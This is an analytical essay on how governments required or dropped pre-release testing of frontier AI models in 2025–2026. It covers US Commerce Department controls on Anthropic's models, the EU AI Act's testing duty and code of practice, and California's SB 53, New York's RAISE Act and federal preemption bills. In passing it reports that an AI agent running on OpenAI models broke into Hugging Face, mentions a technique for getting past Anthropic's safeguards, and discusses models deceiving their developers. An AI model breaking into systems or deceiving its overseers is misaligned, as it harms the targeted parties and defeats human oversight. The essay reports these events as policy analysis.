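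The directive's legal basis was open to challenge. Mayer Brown says that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The letter also treated use of a model over the internet as an export, although the department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, and the case was still pending when the dispute ended.

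Commerce relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. In his letter, described in Axios's *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to reconsider the licence requirements. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

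By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that screens what users ask and what the model answers. In over 99% of cases it blocks the technique that Amazon reported, but it also refuses harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic says the federal testing office tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to assign staff and computing power to joint testing. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic made commitments on security.

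Lutnick wrote that Commerce had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). For those 18 days, the government ran a system very close to the licensing that section 3(c) does not authorise. The government did not breach the clause, because its power came from another statute.

OpenAI received no such letter, but it still changed its plans at the government's request. In late June, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The request was voluntary, but OpenAI had good reason to agree because Commerce had just taken a rival's product off the market. General release followed on 9 July. OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step and said such reviews were not sustainable.

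The episode shows that a government can use an existing statutory power on AI without creating a new mandate. The government acted without a new order, a public comment period or a vote in Congress. Of the five points of durability, this power is strong on legal force and consequences and weak on the other three. The government did not publish its letter, which covered two models from one company. The letter did not require testing, although Anthropic offered more testing as part of the settlement. The shutdown also depended partly on a technical limitation, because a company able to verify nationality could have kept serving American customers.

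### Whether events or legal form brought testing back

The timing supports the view that events matter more than legal form in whether a government returns to testing. Commerce could have collected test results under the Defense Production Act throughout Trump's second term, and the export-control statute dated from 2018. Neither power changed before June 2026, and the same president was in office. The main change was that models had become better at hacking. Within about two months of the Mythos Preview announcement, the administration had expanded its testing agreements and signed an order on pre-release review.

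Public opinion probably made the change easier. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a poll of Republican voters on 22 May in which 79% wanted the government to test models before release and 87% wanted it to have the power to block models that threaten national security. Blocking drew more support than testing, even though a government would usually need tests to know what to block, which suggests that the phrase "national security" raised support. The institute's Michael Kleinman told Kahn that opinion was solidifying "on both the left and the right", but the poll cannot confirm that because it did not include Democrats. It does show that Trump risked little with Republican voters by adopting a modest testing scheme. The poll came out the day after the cancelled signing, so it cannot explain why officials had drafted the order, and there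 is no evidence that it changed Trump's mind.

Events also leave much unexplained. The danger from Mythos was the same on 21 May, when Trump refused to sign, as on 2 June. Lobbying and revisions to the text better explain the twelve-day gap. The government also treated Anthropic more strictly than OpenAI, although their models had similar abilities. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security notes that this led some to suspect the administration was singling the company out.

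Legal form mattered most in determining what happened after a test. Anthropic says it worked with the US government for weeks before the launch to look for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards, but Commerce still restricted the model three days after its release. The government had no agreed rule for how serious a weakness must be before it acts, or for how a company can contest the decision. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that, without an orderly process, the White House would improvise under pressure and probably overreach. Trump had signed the order by 12 June, but its framework was still seven weeks from completion, and the government improvised.

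Both companies pressed the administration to replace case-by-case decisions with a fixed review process, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic also called for a statute that would let the government block unsafe releases under clear and fair procedures. A predictable review may well cost a large developer less than a sudden shutdown.

The main objection to crediting events with the return of testing is that they restored so little of it. Executive Order 14409 covers one kind of danger and is voluntary for developers. A later president could revoke it as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order. It may even prove less durable, because it depends on officials staying alarmed about hacking, and their alarm could fade if defenders repair their systems. Sacks expected instead that a future government would make a voluntary scheme compulsory. So far, the order has not been revoked and testing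 remains voluntary.

The objection is right about the order, but the law did not limit Trump to so little, since the Defense Production Act was still available. The case shows that a sudden danger can bring a government back to testing within weeks, even one that took office promising to cut AI rules, though it is only one case. In the same weeks, officials also told the federal testing office to pause its public reports, so a government that returns to testing because of an emergency may want the results mainly for itself.

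## The EU's AI Act and its code of practice under pressure to deregulate

The EU's AI Act obliges developers to test their most capable models, and no incoming president can revoke it alone. European politics turned against regulation after the elections of June 2024, and in July 2026 EU legislators amended the Act. They postponed its rules for high-risk systems by a year or more but left the testing duty unchanged. The Commission gained the power to enforce that duty on 2 August 2026, and over the next four months it mostly asked companies for information.

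### The statute and the code

The Act calls a frontier model a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". It defines systemic risk as a risk that comes from a model's high-impact capabilities and could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole (*Article 55*, the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of the law).

Article 55 requires providers, the companies that place these models on the EU market, to evaluate each model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include adversarial testing (red-teaming). Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* sets out.

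Article 51 determines which models count. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. According to Mishcon de Reya, the Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts.

Article 55 sets no date for the testing. The Act comes closest to requiring tests before deployment in Recital 114, which calls for the necessary evaluations of a model, "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". Recitals are explanatory passages that guide courts but do not bind companies by themselves. Recital 114 also accepts "internal or independent external testing", so the Act does not clearly require anyone outside the company to test the model.

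Article 56 provides for a code of practice to fill in such details. A provider can rely on the code to show compliance until European standards bodies write a harmonised standard, a technical standard that the Commission recognises. A provider that follows the standard will be presumed to comply. A provider that uses neither must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", according to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a copy of the amended text. A company that leaves the code because it dislikes outside evaluators must still evaluate and red-team its models, but it can argue that tests by its own staff are good enough.

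### What the code asks for

The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. The chapter builds on the frontier safety frameworks that several companies had already published.

A company that signs the code must first identify the systemic risks its model could pose, always including four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it develops scenarios of how harm might occur, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki describes these steps as interconnected, because the scenarios shape the tests and the company's observations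 after release feed back into the analysis.

The tests must usually be at least state of the art. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) accepts a less advanced method only if it can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. This standard can become stricter without an amendment, because a company still using its 2025 tests would no longer meet it once methods improved. It is also open to dispute, because researchers often disagree about which method is best.

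Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators unless they can show that the model is "similarly safe" to another model that already complies with the code. They are also exempt if they cannot appoint a suitably qualified evaluator.

The first exception spares a developer from repeating the whole process for a minor update. But the comparison relies partly on benchmark scores, which can fail to show that one high-scoring model is more dangerous than another. The second exception is sensible while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies little reason to help more evaluators enter the field.

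Before releasing a model, the company sends a report on the model's risks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report has to describe the tests and explain why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company doesn't need the AI Office's approval or a reply before release. The public sees only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

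### Drafting and signing

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. They produced drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). The March draft required outside assessment before release unless a developer could show that its model was safe enough, and the final code kept the same basic rule. The code was due in May, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It came out in July, about three weeks before the duties it explained took effect.

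Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The safety and security chapter, which covers testing, therefore attracted slightly more support than the chapters on copyright and transparency.

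Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission warned companies that did not sign the code that they could expect closer scrutiny. Signing gives a company a more predictable relationship with the regulator, which may explain why so many signed a voluntary code that goes beyond what the statute clearly requires.

### The turn to competitiveness

In September 2024, three months after the European elections, former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi delivered a report to the European Commission in which he partly blamed regulation for Europe's weakness in technology. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen then made cutting red tape a priority for the new term.

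On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" on AI, a single law that would amend several parts of the AI Act. It was part of a wider package to simplify the EU's digital rules and help businesses "innovate, scale, and save on administrative costs", in the words of the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The Commission also justified the proposal by saying that consultations during 2025 had revealed problems in implementing the Act.

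The United States was also pressing the EU to regulate less. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive AI regulation at a summit in Paris in February 2025, and the federal testing office was given the task of opposing "burdensome" foreign rules. In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms. According to Soares, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said the EU would pay "a very big price".

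The omnibus itself shows little sign of American influence. Most frontier developers are American, so a law written to placate Washington would probably have relaxed the frontier duties. Instead, the main relief was a delay for companies that make or use high-risk AI systems, including many European manufacturers and employers. American companies also sell such systems, so the delay helped them somewhat. The threat of retaliation may matter more when the Commission decides whether to fine an American developer.

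### What legislators adopted

Parliament and the Council failed to agree in April 2026 and reached a deal in May, as SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) recorded. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) gives the final vote on 16 June as 423 in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. The Council approved the text on 29 June, and the law took effect on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

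The official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delayed or softened some duties and added others.

| Part of the AI Act | Before the omnibus | After |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and other duties for frontier models (Article 55) | In force from 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | From 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
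| High-risk systems built into regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Training staff to understand AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must support it, with no guaranteed level |
| AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

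Legislators justified the longest delays by pointing out that standards bodies had not finished the standards that tell companies how to comply, and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. This explanation also suited critics of the Act, who wanted more time, but the missing standards were a real problem for any company trying to comply.

The amendments did not change Articles 51 to 55 or the articles on the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies not to treat the amendments as a broad pause in AI regulation.

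Legislators did make one change to the rules on codes of practice. Under the original Article 56(6), the Commission could formally approve a code and give it general validity throughout the EU. Now it can only publish an assessment of whether the code is adequate. According to a recital, formal approval is not strictly necessary because codes have "limited legal effect". Companies that had signed lost nothing, but the Commission lost one way it might have strengthened the code. Article 55 still refers to an "approved code of practice", but the recital makes clear that companies can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

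Elsewhere the omnibus gave the AI Office more power. The Office became the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot. It can inspect these companies' premises, copy their records and question their staff. A new clause requires "adequate resources" for the Office but leaves the amount to the EU's ordinary budget process.

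### A threshold the Commission can change

The Commission can change which models the testing duty covers without the full legislative process. Article 51 lets it amend the 10²⁵ threshold by a delegated act, a decision that supplements or amends details of a statute. The new threshold becomes law unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period they can extend by another three.

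Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pressed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. The Commission preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of digital rules. If it raised the threshold to 10²⁶, the presumption would no longer cover a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, but the Commission could still designate that model individually.

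A higher threshold would not necessarily weaken the mandate. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, support revising the threshold. Legislators set it at 10²⁵ in 2023 to cover the few most capable models of the time, and training runs have grown much larger since then. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. Supervising all of them could distract a small office from the most dangerous ones.

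In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold for systemic risk among the year's priorities and set aside work on the other criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April, the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold. The delay has in effect widened the mandate, while the Commission was trying to reduce regulation elsewhere.

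### The first months of enforcement

The duties for frontier models took effect a year before the European Commission could enforce them. New models had to comply from 2 August 2025, while models already on the market had two more years. During the first year, the AI Office received information from companies and discussed their risk assessments with them. The Commission calls these technical discussions its "first tool of choice" and expected them to continue, or even intensify, after August 2026.

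The Commission has formal powers for cases where discussion is not enough. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the market. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these among the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over frontier AI.

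Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage sets the limit for any company whose turnover exceeds €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Companies with frontier models received extra questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mätzler describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

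Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, monitor a model's use after release, and handle safety advice from outside. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators. Virkkunen would not identify the companies but said they included some of the most advanced developers. Others received no request because they had already been in close contact with the Commission. Separately, the Office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

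These were "simple" requests, the mildest formal step available. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request and then fine it for not replying. By early December there was no public sign that the Commission had fined a developer under the Act or used its power to evaluate a model itself. Taking either step within four months would have been quick for a regulator, so the absence of both does not show that the Commission is reluctant to act.

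In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share models. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the intrusion under the AI Act. The Commission was therefore receiving information under the Act's duty to report incidents before it could punish a company for withholding it.

Staffing may limit what the AI Office can do next. A Commission official told Soares that the Office had 145 staff, including 34 in the compliance team and 38 in the safety team. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigned for early use of the new powers, wants the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Touzet expects the first three to six months to "set the tone for years".

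The Office has also sought outside expertise. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, became its lead scientific adviser and will support model testing. A panel of 60 independent experts has begun to meet, and people who work with developers can report violations through a secure channel, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

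The rules for outside evaluators are still developing. On 27 November the AI Office invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations, which give outsiders employee-like access. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks what qualifications such evaluators need, what they should be able to see and when a company may delay or redact their findings. If embedded evaluation becomes the state of the art, the Office could argue that the code already requires it. The testing duty would then become more demanding without a change to the Act.

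### Whether the statute protected the testing duty

The EU's mandate was stronger in December 2026 than when the deregulatory turn began. Its legal force had not changed, but the threshold covered more models, and companies that ignored the duty now risked fines. Publication remained weak, and there is no public count of the evaluations that companies have carried out. Much of the gain came from a timetable that legislators had written into the Act in 2024. Stopping the Commission's powers from taking effect would have required a new law before August 2026.

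The EU case supports the view that a statute protects a mandate's core while politicians adjust the parts that are easier to change. Trump ended the American reporting duty with one line in an executive order. In the EU, only the Commission could propose a law to weaken the testing duty, and it did not. The pressure took other forms, such as the French and German campaign for a higher threshold. The case also fits the prediction that governments amend testing statutes instead of repealing them.

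But the high-risk rules were in the same statute, with the same legal force and protected by the same procedure, and legislators postponed them only 250 days after the Commission proposed the omnibus. The procedure is evidently not much of an obstacle when most of the people involved want a change. Legal form therefore cannot explain why legislators postponed the high-risk rules but left the testing duty intact.

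Several differences could explain why the high-risk rules were delayed and the testing duty was not. The testing duty was already in force, and a finished code explained it. The European Commission says that most of the relevant companies had signed the code and were putting it into practice, so a delay would have saved them less. The high-risk rules had not yet taken effect, and companies still lacked the standards they needed to comply. Those rules would also have imposed costs on far more businesses, many of them European. The alarm over Claude Mythos Preview had begun shortly before the May deal, which made it a poor time to argue for less testing. Comparing two parts of one law holds the legislature and the political climate constant, but it cannot separate these explanations.

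A more sceptical view is that the testing duty survived because nobody had yet tried to enforce it. It carried no penalties in its first year, and most of the companies it covered tested their models anyway, so they had little reason to lobby for its removal. Serious resistance is more likely when the Commission orders a company to withdraw a model or fines an American developer. Because the Commission also negotiates trade for the EU, it will then have to weigh enforcing the Act against its relations with Washington. Having the legal power to act does not guarantee that the Commission will use it. The US Commerce Department, for example, had the authority to collect test results but left it unused.

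Some evidence suggests that the Commission may not give way. It announced the Google fine despite American criticism of its digital rules, and it sent formal requests to AI developers within weeks of Trump's threats. But requesting documents commits the Commission to little, and the Google case arose under a different law. Sceptics are right that no one yet knows whether the duty will last under real enforcement. The duty has still achieved something, because companies signed a demanding code and reported to the AI Office while the Commission had no power to fine them.

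The EU case is also weak evidence of what a hostile successor would do. Von der Leyen's first Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and her second proposed the omnibus, so some of the politicians who trimmed the law had also helped make it. They moved to the right within a governing coalition that still supported having an AI Act. The change resembles Trump's own shift on testing in 2026 more than the handover from Biden to Trump. To repeal the testing duty, opponents would need a proposal from the Commission, whose present term runs until after the European elections of 2029.

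## American state laws and the contest with Congress and the White House

Congress has never required developers to test frontier models, but two large states have come close. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. Both require the largest developers to publish and follow a safety policy, though neither lists the tests they must run. Both are statutes, so no president can revoke them, but Congress could override them. Republicans in Congress and the White House have repeatedly sought such an override since 2025, but had not succeeded by early December 2026.

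### From a duty to test to a duty to follow a policy

California's legislature first passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The bill would have required developers to assess whether a model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties, before using or releasing it, and to keep a record of the tests. It would also have prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that a model's size and cost are poor measures of how dangerous it is.

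Newsom then convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53, the bill based on that report, as a "light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning and other training. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how they "approach" ten subjects. These include how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how they use outside assessors, and how they review the results before releasing a model or using it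 extensively inside the company. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results.

The duty to run any particular test therefore comes from the company's own policy. Suppose one developer's framework promises a week of outside red-teaming for biological risks before each release, and another's promises only an internal review. The first developer breaks the law if it skips the outside test, while the second can legally release a model without one. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

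This arrangement gives companies a reason to word their policies cautiously, because a vague promise is harder to break than a precise one. But it also legally binds a company to its policy for as long as the policy stands, and prohibits materially false statements about whether the company is following it.

Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue, while the EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its turnover. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. Lawmakers also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Smaller developers that train a frontier model also have some reporting duties, but the penalty clause does not apply to these developers.

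### New York's law before and after its amendments

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that lawmakers amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

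Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They replaced much of the Act's text with language from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. They removed the prohibition on risky releases and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The Act had originally covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, but lawmakers replaced that test with California's $500 million revenue threshold.

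| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as amended (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Who has the main duties | Any developer of such a model | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
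| Duty to test before release | Yes | Only what the company's own policy promises | Only what the company's own policy promises |
| Duty to publish and follow a policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, or 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the amended Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services with power to make rules. That office could make New York's law more demanding over time by making its general duties more specific without new legislation. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but it cannot make them itself.

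Both states dropped their strictest provisions before any developer had to comply with them. Neither state had a change of government, as the same party held its governorship and legislature throughout. In both, supporters accepted a weaker law to get one passed.

### What SB 53 has revealed so far

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The public can read developers' frameworks and the reports they publish with new models, but not these incident reports, which are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office must publish anonymised totals every year from 1 January 2027, so no official figures will appear during the reporting requirement's first year.

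Those figures may be low even if models misbehave often. California's definition covers a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. It covers deception by a model even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception undermines the developer's controls outside a test and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The definition would probably not have covered the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI reported to the EU, unless the agent had also deceived OpenAI in that way.

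An early dispute showed how hard it can be to enforce a policy that a company wrote itself. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this, saying the framework required them only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Only the attorney general could have asked a court to settle what the framework meant.

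### The moratorium and the executive order

The first serious attempt to override state AI laws came before either state had enacted its frontier law. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. The Institute for Law & AI says this moratorium would have replaced them with "essentially nothing". The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it from the bill.

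Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests. Republican senators had been negotiating a shorter moratorium until the day before, and when the talks collapsed, even its main champion, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it. Supporters could not agree on a version that would pass, but many still wanted to override state laws.

In November 2025, Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). On 11 December he signed an executive order on a national policy framework for AI. It directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order required the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to withhold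 some broadband grants from states whose AI laws it considered onerous.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law or excuse a company from obeying one. Under the Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, but a president's policy preference is not federal law, so the president must rely on a power that Congress or the Constitution has already granted. An agency can override state rules with its own regulation only if a statute gives it authority over the subject. An agency can also attach conditions to grants, but only within the limits Congress set when it provided the money.

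The president can also have government lawyers challenge state laws in court, but they need a legal argument that a judge will accept. They could argue that a state law burdens trade between states too heavily. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. They could also argue that a state violates free speech by forcing companies to publish statements. A federal appeals court accepted a version of this argument in 2024, when it blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report on how they moderate content. SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely heavily on publication, so this argument may threaten them more than it would threaten a law that only required tests.

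The order did not stop either state. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and SB 53 took effect on schedule. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reported that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", while leaving states some of their authority. By asking Congress to act, the White House acknowledged that the order alone could not override state laws.

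### A federal replacement with a three-year limit

On 4 June 2026, two days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on voluntary reviews, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not state laws on their use or deployment. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office listed the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois among those the bill would have "federalized".

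Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft offered new federal rules in return. Large developers would have had to publish frameworks much like California's, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. State attorneys general could have enforced these rules, but the federal government could have paused a state's lawsuit by filing its own, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

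The draft also defined some terms more broadly than the states do. A loss of control could have counted as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the definition left out models that deceive their developers. It is therefore hard to say whether the draft was stronger or weaker than SB 53 overall.

Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that the bill would turn the existing floor on state legislation "into a federal ceiling". States could no longer have added stricter rules, as a floor allows, and would have had to wait for Congress, which moves slowly, to respond to each new danger.

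The draft could also have left developers subject to neither state nor federal rules for a time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that the override of state laws could take effect quickly, while the federal rules depended on test methods and a supply of qualified assessors that did not yet exist. The Institute for Law & AI opposed the draft too, but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

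The three-year limit would have made the loss less permanent. A state law that federal law overrides is generally not repealed, and it can take effect again if the override expires. By then, though, companies would have built their procedures around the federal rules and had a strong reason to lobby for an extension.

### Bills that would require testing

In July 2026 Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It replaced the blanket override of state laws on AI development with preemption of state law on three functions. A new under secretary of commerce would have licensed private "independent verification organisations" to audit developers, and would have had 180 days to begin or complete each of three sets of rules, depending on the final wording.

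The annual audits would have applied to developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

The House did not vote on it. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Those talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

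Individual senators tried to pass AI bills by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote unless someone objects. In September, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried this with a bill to create an emergency "kill switch" for AI, but the Senate blocked it (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). A Republican objection also stopped an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). Because one objection is enough to block a bill, these failures are weak evidence of how many senators would have voted for either one.

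By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The comparison below draws on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
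| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Outside evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards and tests before internal or public use |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
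| Republican sponsor | None | None | Maloy |

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. The federal testing office could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require people to keep meaningful control over AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. The act was still a discussion draft, and its sponsors were asking for comments.

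These bills would create a duty to submit to testing, which neither state law does. They also would not override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a "remarkable shift" in what is politically acceptable. In June, even Trahan, a Democrat, had backed an override. After that, incidents involving AI agents alarmed lawmakers over the summer, and a coalition ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies urged the Senate not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026).

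### Many legislatures and one Congress

When several states pursue similar mandates, a veto or repeal in one doesn't stop the others. After Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, New York lawmakers passed their own bill, and Illinois lawmakers later passed one too. Even a single surviving state law can preserve much of the benefit, because when a developer publishes its safety policy to comply with California law, people everywhere can read it.

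But the states share one vulnerability. Suppose that each of three states has a 20% chance of repealing its law within four years, and that these chances are independent. The chance that all three laws disappear is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If there is also a 25% chance that Congress overrides them all, the chance of losing all three rises to

1 − (0.75 × 0.992) = 25.6%.

With ten states instead of three, it would still be 25%. Adding states protects against local repeals but does almost nothing about a federal override, unless it also changes how likely Congress is to act.

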